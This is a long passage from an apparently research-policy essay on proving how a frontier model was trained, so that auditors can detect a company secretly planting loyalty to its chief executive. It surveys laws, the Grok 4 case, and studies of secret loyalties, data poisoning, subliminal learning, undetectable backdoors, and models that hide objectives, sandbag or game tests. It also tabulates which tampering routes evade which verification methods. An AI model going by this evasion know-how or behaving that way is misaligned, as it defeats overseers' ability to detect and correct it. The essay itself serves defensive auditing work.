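An append-only log lets people add entries but not change or delete them. A company can build one with write-once drives or a hash chain. An engineer who secretly added the essays about the chief executive to the training data couldn't later remove the entry recording them. The chief executive could order staff to copy the log to new drives without that entry and destroy the old ones. Publishing the latest hash every day would expose this. But the chief executive could also have a small team train on the essays without logging them. The weights would then change for no recorded reason, and outsiders could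 discover this only by replaying the run or checking the computation another way.

Banerjee and Aarne would also require more than one person to approve changes to datasets and filters, and the release of new models. An engineer would then have to persuade a colleague, but a chief executive can choose the approvers and promote or dismiss them. The rule binds the chief executive only if at least one approver answers to somebody else, such as an outside auditor, and the system has no secret override.

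They also suggest keeping copies of the data in several locations and rehashing them regularly. The company's leaders can have every copy changed unless a regulator or auditor holds one. The company could encrypt that copy to protect its trade secrets, as long as independent trustees had the key. A published hash is cheaper, but it doesn't help if the company says it has lost the file. Outside custody is probably the strongest of these safeguards against a dishonest leader, though it covers only the data the company hands over.

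All these measures are also useful because a chief executive would need help from more people to get around them, and any of those people might report it.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which published Banerjee and Aarne's report, is a think tank, and the report makes four recommendations to the US government:

- Intelligence agencies should test companies' security by trying to break in, while private specialists try to poison models on separate test systems. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, the tests could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts.
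- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should write voluntary security standards that cover data provenance, access controls and checks on the weights in use.
- The Department of Homeland Security should set up a centre where companies and agencies can share information about attacks, including data poisoning.
- Government research agencies should hire three programme managers to work on detecting tampered models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that might be compromised.

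The proposed standards have three levels, based on the attacker's resources. The lowest assumes about 10 people with up to $1 million, and the highest 1,000 people with nearly $1 billion. A chief executive doesn't fit this scale, because someone who already runs the company doesn't need a budget to break in. The report does warn about executives, so it would be useful to add a test in which the attacker plays an executive and can give staff orders. The research on detecting tampered models would help no matter who did the tampering.

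Banerjee and Aarne also mention in a footnote that a government could buy AI from several developers and use the models to check each other's work. This doesn't rely on any one developer's honesty, although it would be less effective if the models had learned from each other's output.

### What companies have published, and the Grok 4 case

No frontier company seems to have published evidence that it keeps a complete, tamper-proof record. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely publish system cards, but these only summarize a model's training data, alignment methods and test results.

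The behaviour of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 illustrates how little outsiders can learn without a complete record. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Elon Musk's views. Howard was the first to document this behaviour, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

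In the blog post *Grok*, Simon Willison (2025) reports a similar result on his first attempt. He asked Grok to say in one word which side it supported. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched his posts on X, and answered "Israel". For another user, Grok instead searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long answer comparing the arguments on both sides.

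When Willison asked Grok for its system prompt, the text didn't mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. This counted against the simplest explanation, which was an instruction in the prompt to look up Musk's opinions when somebody asked for Grok's own. Willison guessed that Grok looked them up because it could identify xAI as its builder and Musk as xAI's owner.

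xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days earlier, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the company had also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

This explanation is plausible, but outsiders couldn't rule out that training had rewarded Grok for agreeing with Musk, whether on purpose or by accident. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) notes that Musk had openly tried to make Grok a challenger to what he saw as the tech industry's "woke" orthodoxy. Outsiders could see the prompt and the model's answers, but not the training data, graders or earlier checkpoints, and xAI hadn't published a system card.

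With a complete record, an auditor could have tested successive checkpoints to find when the habit first appeared. If it appeared just after a stage of reinforcement learning that gave higher scores to answers matching Musk's views, that stage would be the likely cause. If the auditor found no such scores or examples, xAI's explanation would be much more convincing.

xAI does post Grok's system prompts on the website GitHub, where anyone can see what changed and when. That is a useful public record of one row in the table, but users can't confirm that xAI's servers run the posted version. The case was also unusually easy to spot because Grok displayed its searches. A model that already knew its principal's views wouldn't need to look them up.

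### What the law requires as of December 2026

The main disclosure laws in Europe and the United States don't require companies to give anyone a complete training record.

In the European Union, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary should cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so a company that hid a stage would be breaking the rules. But companies have to provide little detail. They report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, the largest being more than 10 trillion tokens. They list the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of the websites they scraped, by amount of content. They describe most other sources in general terms and don't have to disclose the exact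 mix of data.

The company could therefore list its essays about the chief executive under "other sources" and describe them, truthfully, as writing by its staff. It could also leave them out with little risk of discovery. The EU's AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since August 2026, can check whether a company filled in the template correctly, but it doesn't check whether the company trained on specific content. The summary would become more useful if evidence of a hidden training stage came from elsewhere, because it would then show that the company had made a false public statement. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

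The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) focuses on catastrophic risk. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework for managing these risks and a report with each new frontier model. The report doesn't have to describe the training data. A separate California law requires developers to post documentation about their data, but only at a high level.

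Several definitions in SB 53 are poorly suited to catching a dishonest developer. The framework must cover "unauthorized modification" of unreleased weights, but a company could argue that a change its chief executive ordered was authorised. One kind of reportable incident involves a model deceiving its developer, but a secretly loyal model might deceive everyone else on the developer's behalf. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so the law might not cover a model that quietly helped its principal gain political influence. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not.

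New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither requirement would reveal a training stage that a company kept secret.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible for them.

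These audits check whether a company has followed the law and its own safety framework. The law doesn't require the framework to include a record of training data, so an auditor could approve a company that had none. But if a company promised in its framework to record every training stage, the auditor would have to check that it did. Breaking that promise could cost the company up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Companies could make Plan A enforceable by including this promise, but a company with something to hide would probably leave it out.

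An employee might be more likely than an auditor to expose a hidden training stage. Illinois requires large developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously, and a company doesn't have to share a report with an executive whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. But the new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across the essays while preparing training data might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead.

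## A planted loyalty and what its training data showed

Under Plan A, an auditor can read everything that went into a model. That access helps only if the auditor can recognise tampering in the record. The closest evidence comes from researchers who planted hidden aims in models and then tested how well auditors could find them.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger planted the same loyalty to one politician, whom the paper doesn't name, in three versions of Qwen-2.5, an open language model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In about 70% of test conversations where a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the plan, even if it was violent. When the user was not an extremist, or when another politician stood to gain, they almost always behaved like ordinary assistants.

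### What auditors learned by asking

Lamerton and Roger questioned the models in five ways. They asked directly about a secret loyalty. They wrote the first words of the model's answer and let it continue, and did the same with a supposedly private scratchpad. They removed the chat format and gave the model raw text to complete. Finally, they let the model write the user's messages as well as its own.

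They repeated all this for auditors who knew different amounts at the start. A person checked the answers, and each figure in the table is the share of 150 answers that revealed the loyalty.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| What activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
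| Whom the model favours | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the politician and what activates the loyalty | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Questioning revealed nothing unless the auditor knew the politician's name, even if the auditor knew exactly what activated the loyalty. With the name, only a few answers in a hundred were revealing, but a single genuine confession would be strong evidence because the original Qwen models never produced a false one in these tests. At a rate of 3.3%, an auditor who collected 150 answers would have a better than 99% chance of getting at least one. Someone would have to check the answers by hand, though, because only 71 of the 106 answers an AI judge flagged across the study were genuine.

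The loyalty was harder to expose when poisoned conversations made up less of the training data. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7B models in which 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data was poisoned and the rest was ordinary chat. The loyalty still activated in 56–65% of the relevant test conversations. When the auditor knew which politician was involved, questioning exposed the loyalty in one answer out of 150 for each of the first two models and in none for the 3.125% model.

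An automated auditor called Petri, which holds longer conversations with a model, did no better at first. Its scores for the loyal models stayed close to those for the originals until it had both the politician's identity and the activating conditions. The loyal behaviour then appeared in 40–50% of its conversations with the three main models, but this was hard to interpret because the original 1.5B model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations.

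All these auditors worked from outside the model. Someone who can examine its internal activity might do better, and Lamerton and Roger suggest that others try this on their models.

### What a monitor found in the data

Reading the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted datasets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each conversation was as training data. They didn't tell the model about the politician or the loyalty.

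| Share of data poisoned | Expected in 100 samples | Rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Precision | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 | 71% | 7–8 |
| 6.25% | 6.3 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3.1 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 2 |

Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. An auditor also needs recall, the share of poisoned samples that the monitor flagged, to know how many it missed. Lamerton and Roger report only precision, but the poison fractions allow a rough estimate of recall. The three sets of 100 should have contained about 22 poisoned samples in total. The monitor gave its top rating to nine of them, so it missed about 13, or roughly 60%.

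This estimate is uncertain because the 100 samples from the 12.5% dataset could easily have contained from 6 to 19 poisoned ones by chance. The poisoned set may also have included polite refusals by the model, which would look harmless to any reader. If so, the monitor probably caught a larger share of the openly harmful conversations. It may also have given some of the others a 4.

The monitor's misses matter little if its purpose is to raise an alarm, because one catch is enough. A person who reads a conversation in which an assistant encourages violence on behalf of a politician learns the politician's name. Across the six models, auditors who didn't know the name learned nothing from 2,700 answers, while a monitor with no special knowledge found the poison by reading 300 conversations. But if the company wants to remove the poison before training, missing 60% would leave most of it in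 the data.

An auditor could measure recall directly by hiding known poisoned samples in the data and counting how many the monitor finds. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar test, which they call canary testing, to check whether someone has sabotaged a company's data filters.

Precision fell because the monitor's false-alarm rate stayed at about 2% while the amount of poisoned data kept halving. The monitor wrongly gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in each set of 100. If only one sample in 1,000 were poisoned, a monitor with the same error rates would flag about 50 harmless samples for every poisoned one.

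### Auditing with and without the training data

Someone questioning an AI has to work out what to suspect, and they can get an idea from its training data. An earlier experiment at Anthropic also suggests this. In 2025, Marks and colleagues organised an auditing game in which, according to Anthropic, four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this.

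Three of the four teams found the objective, and all three had access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth team could only question the model and failed. Because it had neither the weights nor the data, the result doesn't show which made the difference, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data.

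The game doesn't show how often such audits would succeed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which describes a similar exercise with models that deliberately underperform on tests, explains that a team can't repeat a blind audit once it knows the answer. The hidden objective in the Anthropic game also affected the model's behaviour in many situations. The loyalty Lamerton and Roger planted appeared only with certain extremists, so even an auditor with the weights might have found it harder to notice.

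With AI auditors, researchers can repeat the game as often as they like. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to hide one of 14 behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The investigator could question the model and, in some versions, use tools that read the model's internal activity, but it never received the training data.

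The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, averaging 51% for the easiest group and 22% for the hardest. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped less than tools that generated many varied prompts. The investigator was again Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models would probably do better.

In one of the failed investigations, the model cheated on programming tasks by writing programs that passed the specific tests but didn't solve the problem. A tool gave the investigator a good clue by showing that the model was representing the formats used in programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a suspicion is easy compared with coming up with the right one.

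### Finding 250 documents in a frontier dataset

The search was fairly easy for Lamerton and Roger's monitor because at least 3% of the data was poisoned. A simple backdoor can need far less poisoned data. The figure of 250 documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models in four sizes and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

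The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Suppose 250 poisoned documents were enough for a frontier model, which nobody has shown. Banerjee and Aarne's example model trains on 100 trillion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per document, that is 100 billion documents, of which one in 400 million would be poisoned. A random sample would need about 1.2 billion documents for a 95% chance of including a poisoned one. At one document a minute, 10,000 people working full time would need about a year to read that sample.

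An AI monitor could read that much, but it would also have to recognise the poison. The sample would contain three poisoned documents on average, and with the error rates estimated above, the monitor would flag one of them along with roughly 25 million harmless documents. Random sampling is therefore close to useless against a small amount of poison in a pretraining dataset. An auditor with the whole dataset would do better to search for patterns. For example, the poisoned documents in this experiment all contained the same trigger followed by random text, which a program could look for.

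A loyalty may be easier to find than a simple backdoor because it seems to need more data. Lamerton and Roger planted theirs with about 60,000 training conversations, whereas a backdoor that made the same 7B model declare its love for the politician after a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000. If a company hid 60,000 conversations like these among 10 million post-training examples, a random sample of 500 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the auditor's monitor missed 60% of the planted conversations, a sample of 1,250 would give the same chance of catching one. This check would take little work and be well worth doing, though it isn't clear that a frontier model would need as many examples as a small one.

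When a behaviour is planted may matter too. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. A builder who wanted a planted behaviour to last would therefore have a reason to add it late, which gives auditors a reason to start with the last stages of the record.

### Data that shows no sign of the trait

All these estimates assume that a poisoned sample looks wrong to somebody. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, shows that it need not. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the design of their experiment:

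1. The researchers give a model, the teacher, some trait. They might simply instruct it to love owls.
2. They ask the teacher to do something unrelated, such as continuing sequences of numbers.
3. They train another model, the student, on the teacher's answers, without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student about animals.

The student often says that it likes owls, although it has trained only on numbers. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), it also mentions owls in answers to everyday questions, and a human reader or an AI judge can find little or no trace of the preference in the training data. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues note in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) that students can inherit harmful traits the same way, even after filtering has removed every visible reference to the trait.

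Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why the teacher and student usually need to share a base model. In a simplified version, both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and acquiring the trait has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to a small change in each weight. The student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes a training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. With a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, the step is $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. To see whether it points the same way as the teacher's change, we can multiply the two together:

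$$\Delta^\top \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta \,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whether the prompt is about owls or numbers. If the student had started from different weights, its outputs would respond differently to changes in those weights, and the argument would no longer hold.

The theorem covers one small training step and doesn't guarantee that the student will show the trait. In two studies that Egan and colleagues cite, the trait disappeared when the student's system prompt differed between training and testing. The most common demonstrations also involve preferences, such as a liking for owls, that are much simpler than a plan to help a chief executive gain power. But auditors can't dismiss the possibility that a loyalty could spread this way, because a builder always has access to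 its own base model and companies commonly train models on text that related models wrote.

### Harmless facts that add up

A reader can understand every item in a dataset and still miss the items' combined effect on a model. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, trained a model on biographical details that matched Adolf Hitler's but were harmless on their own. The model began to answer as Hitler, although the data never included his name.

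A monitor that rates one sample at a time, as Lamerton and Roger's did, would probably flag none of these details. A monitor might identify the person if it read the details together, but somebody would first have to think of grouping them, and in a frontier dataset they could be scattered among billions of other documents.

Data can also have bad effects that nobody intended. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites several cases in which training on a narrow task changed a model's behaviour much more widely, and one in which harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training. An auditor who traced a bad behaviour to a particular dataset would still have to find out whether anyone had intended it.

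*Phantom Transfer* (2026) showed that better filters won't necessarily solve the problem. Auditors can't rely on testing the finished model either, because *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a builder can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers will find.

### Who or what produced each item

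The proof about undetectable backdoors concerns the finished model. A builder still has to insert the backdoor, and a complete record would include that step. Similarly, an auditor who can't see anything wrong with a data file can still ask who made it, how and why.

A full record of generated data includes the prompt that the teacher received. In the owl experiment, that prompt told the teacher to love owls, so an auditor would need to read only that line to find the planted preference, even though no one could learn anything about owls by reading the numbers.

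If the builder had instead trained the preference into the teacher, the prompt would look normal, and the auditor would have to examine the teacher's training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studied the effect in a small model, Pythia-160M, and concluded that understanding what a teacher passes on requires examining its training data as well as the preferences it expresses. The auditor may have to trace the model's origins back through several earlier models.

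*Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), a paper on artificial speech data, makes a related distinction between how each generated item was made and how it affected a model. If nobody recorded how the items were made, researchers who try to trace the model's behaviour back to its data can't interpret their results clearly.

A record of origins would also help an auditor assess the company's essays about its chief executive. Even if the wording were faultless, the record could show that the chief executive's office commissioned the essays, that three people had access to the file, and that the file skipped the usual filters. A collection of biographical details that all match one man would raise similar questions, and the auditor can ask whoever chose them what the model was supposed to learn.

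Recorded origins alone can't settle whether someone tampered with a model's values. Banerjee and Aarne say that AI companies increasingly train on generated data, so a record that reads "one of our own models wrote this" could apply to a large part of a dataset and would hardly narrow the search. A dishonest executive could also claim that a file had an ordinary purpose, such as improving the model's prose. Auditors would have to look for unusual combinations, such as a teacher model with an unexplained stage of fine-tuning whose output was used in the last week of training.

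### From a suspicion to a test

A suspicion drawn from the training record can make testing the model far more efficient. Lamerton and Roger point out that searching for a loyalty by trying every plausible principal with every plausible activating condition would take too much computation. With 50 principals, 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, the search would need 100,000 conversations. If the record pointed to one principal, the search would need 2,000.

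The other principals would still be useful for comparison. When Lamerton and Roger, who knew which politician the 7B model was loyal to, questioned it about him or her, 18% of its answers revealed support. When they asked about four other politicians instead, the figure was 4–8%. Without that comparison, an auditor might mistake a model that goes along with any leading question for a loyal one.

Other tests look for the trait in the changes that training makes to the weights. When Banerjee and Aarne wrote their report, they knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) have since found, in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, that data from a biased teacher produces gradients that correlate with the bias, and they see promise in using this to audit data.

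Egan and colleagues go further and recover a trait without knowing in advance what it is. They train separate copies of the base model on several datasets, all generated by the same teacher but each for a different task. The teacher's trait should change every copy in nearly the same way, while the skills needed vary by task.

Suppose there are three datasets, and the trait moves the copies by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in one direction, while programming skill moves them by 7, 1 and 1 in another. The average movement is 1 for the trait and 3 for programming, so averaging alone would mostly find programming. But the variance is about 0.0067 for the trait and 8 for programming. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 150 for the trait and 0.4 for programming, and the trait now stands out. For real models, the calculation is

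$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in the weights, $S$ describes how the changes vary between datasets, and $\hat{u}$ is the estimated direction of the trait. The researchers then exaggerate the model's movement in that direction and see what it talks about. In their tests on a 7B model, it began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions.

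The method fits well with a provenance record, because the auditor has to know which datasets came from the same teacher. But it returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it only on preferences for animals. A loyalty that appears only with certain users might not show up in unrelated answers, however much the auditor exaggerates it.

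A more direct test would be to repeat part of the post-training without the suspicious items and compare how the two versions treat the chief executive. Judging by Chang and colleagues' results, the versions should differ very little if nobody tampered with the training, and the auditor would already know whom to ask the models about.

A loyalty that needs a password is harder to test because neither version would show it in ordinary questioning. But if the builder taught the password through examples, those examples must contain it. The auditor could look for unusual phrases that recur in the suspicious items and try each one on the released model.

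## One tampered frontier run seen by each method

These methods are hard to compare because researchers designed them for different disputes and tested them on models of very different sizes. This section therefore applies them to one invented example, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose a company pretrains a frontier model for a million steps on 100 trillion tokens and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. It then post-trains the model for another 20,000 steps, most of them reinforcement learning. Finally, it serves the model to customers and uses it to help build the next one.

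At some point, the company makes the model loyal to its chief executive. It could use any of seven kinds of tampering:

- undeclared data, which the company leaves out of the record
- disguised data, which it declares but words so that no reader would notice the purpose
- chosen randomness, such as a convenient seed
- a biased grader or reward model, which gives higher scores to answers that favour the chief executive
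- a compromised teacher, meaning a loyal model that writes some of the training text
- an edit to the finished weights
- a swap at deployment, so that users get a different model from the one the verifier checked

### What each method would reveal

In this table, every method works as designed, so nobody has extracted a signing key or opened a chip. The company keeps its data private wherever the method allows, and the verifier reads whatever it receives. "Might" means detection depends on which steps the verifier samples or whether somebody notices something odd. The zero-knowledge proof row refers to the frontier blueprint, which proves only a sample of the run.

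| Method | Undeclared data | Disguised data | Chosen randomness | Biased grader | Compromised teacher | Weight edit | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed training log | Might | Might | Misses | Misses | Misses | Might | Misses |
| Committed data order | Might | Might | Might | Misses | Misses | Might | Misses |
| Signed step record | Might | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Reveals | Misses |
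| Zero-knowledge proof | Might | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Might | Misses |
| Hardware attestation | Reveals | Misses | Misses | Might | Misses | Reveals | Reveals |
| Exact replay of the whole run | Reveals | Might | Misses | Might | Misses | Reveals | Misses |
| Developer's own record | Misses | Might | Misses | Might | Might | Misses | Misses |

The methods that best protect the company's secrets are the worst at detecting disguised data. With signed records, zero-knowledge proofs and attestation, nobody outside the company has to see the essays about the chief executive. The other methods reveal at least some of the data, which gives a reader or an AI monitor a chance to spot the poison, though the poison that a monitor caught in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* was openly harmful rather than disguised.

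Almost every method misses chosen randomness because the seed is part of the record. A replay uses the same seed and gets the same result, however many seeds the company looked at first. A committed data order limits the company's choice of randomness. With any of these methods, the verifier could remove that choice by supplying the seed once the company has committed to its data. Chosen randomness is probably the least dangerous of the seven, since a seed can strengthen the effect of the data but can't add anything to the data.

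The entries for a biased grader depend on whether anyone can examine the grader. In a signed step record, the model's answers and their scores arrive as part of the batch, so the record covers the update but not the program that produced the scores. An attested machine can also run the grader. Inspectors have to read the attested code anyway, so they might notice a crude rule. They couldn't read a reward model in the same way, but an auditor with a copy could give it pairs of answers that differ only in whom they favour and compare the scores.

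An exact replay of the whole run misses a compromised teacher because the auditor trains on the text that the teacher wrote. The replayed model picks up the same loyalty, and its weights match the original's. Filtering that text may not help either. *Phantom Transfer* reports that a teacher's hidden preference passed to models from other families through harmless-looking data and survived all 11 data-level defences tested, although audits of the finished models sometimes caught it.

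The auditor could also have the teacher write the text again from the prompt the company reported. If the company had lied about the prompt, the new text wouldn't match the old. This check requires exactly reproducible text generation, and it wouldn't expose a loyalty that came from the teacher's own training.

An edit to the finished weights is easier to hide in a training log than in a signed step record, because the company writes the log. The company can list the edited weights as the last checkpoint, and the verifier will notice only if they replay the last segment and the edit is larger than the tolerance. In a signed record, the released weights have to match a fingerprint that the program made during the run.

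Only attestation reveals a swap, because the other methods check nothing after the weights are finished. Proofs of individual answers could fill this gap. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a vendor's figure of 53 tokens per second for proved answers from Gemma 4 31B on a single H100. Any such check must also cover the system prompt because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, someone could put a backdoor's password there.

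### How many altered steps random replay would catch

Four of the methods in the table check only part of the run. For the million pretraining steps, the sampling formula from proof-of-learning, $1-(1-p)^k$, gives these chances of catching at least one altered step:

| Altered steps | 1,000 steps replayed (0.1%) | 10,000 steps replayed (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.996% |
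| 10,000 | 99.995% | over 99.999% |

The chance of catching the company depends on how many altered steps the verifier can expect in its sample, which is the share of steps replayed times the number altered, or $pk$. The chance is about 63% if the verifier expects one altered step, 95% if it expects three, and nearly 100% if it expects ten. If pretraining cost $100 million, replaying 1% of it would cost about $1 million. Choi and colleagues point out that a government replaying every developer's training in full would need to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

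These odds apply when the verifier picks individual steps, which requires the weights from just before each one. Witnesses has them because it replays steps during the run. A verifier who arrives later has only the 1,000 checkpoints, so its 1% sample consists of ten whole segments. If the company scattered its 100 altered steps across the run, the verifier would still have about a 63% chance of catching one. If all 100 were in the same segment, the chance would drop to 1%. Choi and colleagues suggest that the company could rerun a chosen segment and save checkpoints more often, so that the verifier could replay smaller pieces. That would reduce the verifier's work but wouldn't improve the odds.

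The verifier should also check every link between segments, which takes only about 1,000 hash comparisons. Otherwise, the company could edit the weights between two segments, and even replaying every segment would not reveal the change. The check forces the company to hide the edit inside a segment, where a 1% sample has a 1% chance of finding it. At the ends of the run, the verifier should always confirm that the starting weights came from an agreed seed, replay the final segment, and check that the released model matches the result.

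Post-training is short enough to replay completely. Its 20,000 steps are twice as many as in the 1% sample of pretraining, although reinforcement learning steps usually take more computation because the model has to write its answers first. If the replay is exact, the verifier will catch even a single altered step.

Suppose the verifier can replay 30,000 steps. If it spreads them over the whole run, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 altered steps in pretraining, but only a 3% chance of catching a single altered step in post-training. If it replays all of post-training and uses the other 10,000 steps on pretraining, those chances become 63% and 100%. The second plan seems better. Behaviour planted in pretraining would have to survive post-training, so a company that wants it to last has a reason to add it late.

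Hardware errors complicate these figures because they also cause mismatches. If the invented run had the 100 to 1,000 unnoticed GPU errors that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect, a 1% sample would include one to ten of them even if the company had done nothing wrong. A verifier who finds one mismatch should therefore replay the neighbouring steps and check how the weights differ before accusing anyone.

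### What the methods share and where they differ

All these methods make it harder for the company to change its account of the run, but someone else still has to judge whether the training it describes was innocent. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof that fails if the builder swaps in an unapproved example, changes a setting, or skips or reorders updates. The proof is still valid if the approved examples include the essays about the chief executive. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) similarly says that attestation shifts trust from the model to whoever vouches for it, and that an attacker who controls the training environment can obtain a valid attestation for a poisoned run.

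The methods differ more in whom the verifier must trust, what the company must reveal, and how large a model anyone has tried them on.

| Method | Whom the verifier must trust | What the company reveals | Largest test so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed training log | Nobody, if it has suitable chips | Weights and sampled data | Fine-tuning, 14 billion parameters |
| Committed data order | Nobody, if it has suitable chips | All data, code and weights | Pretraining, 1 billion |
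| Signed step record | A program on the company's machine | Starting and finished weights | Training, 2 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, and network taps in the blueprint | Often the training procedure | Fine-tuning steps, 13 billion |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker and whoever guards the chips | Hashes and the code | Fine-tuning, 8 billion |
| Exact replay of the whole run | Nobody, if it can afford the run | Everything | A 1-billion-parameter model built for replay |
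| Developer's own record | The company and anyone who holds a copy | Everything, to the auditor | No published frontier example |

With replay, only a verifier who reruns the training can check the result without trusting anybody. Everyone else has to trust that verifier, or at least one of several. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trust because anyone can check it.

Zero-knowledge proofs also hide less than the name suggests. Balan and colleagues point out that they usually reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the verifier needs to know which procedure the proof covers. The frontier blueprint keeps the procedure private, so the auditor can't check it for a rule that favours the chief executive.

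None of the tests in the table comes close to frontier scale. Xia and colleagues report that producing a zero-knowledge proof of a LoRA fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a month of post-training would take the same machines about 83 years. Proving one step for a 7-billion-parameter model also takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time.

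The most realistic combination for a company starting now is probably a committed data set, a seed from the verifier, a signed record of pretraining, a full replay of post-training and attested deployment. A trusted cluster like the one Shavit proposes would let a verifier do the replay without taking any data away. This combination would cover undeclared data, weight edits and swaps fairly well. For disguised data, biased graders and compromised teachers, it would give auditors something reliable to examine.

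### What has to be in place before training

Most of this has to be ready before training starts. Publishing the hash of a data set after training shows only that the company hasn't changed the data since publishing the hash. The verifier can't supply a seed after the run. Nobody can replay the run exactly if the company didn't fix the order of additions, or examine the text that a teacher wrote if the company deleted it.

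Hardware may take even longer to prepare. Shavit warned in 2023 that owners already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that it might be impossible to add the features or even to find all the chips. Forethought argues that companies may likewise have to start building systems to record their training data well before the danger arrives, if defenders can win only when companies record all of it.

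A verifier that arrives after training can still test the model, read whatever data the company kept, and ask for attested deployment from then on. It can also use the method of Liang and colleagues to have the hidden weights scored on texts of its choice. An unusually good score on a leaked essay would suggest that the model had trained on it. The verifier could also compare scores on texts praising the chief executive with scores on texts praising somebody else. These tests can raise suspicion, but the verifier can't reconstruct the run from them.

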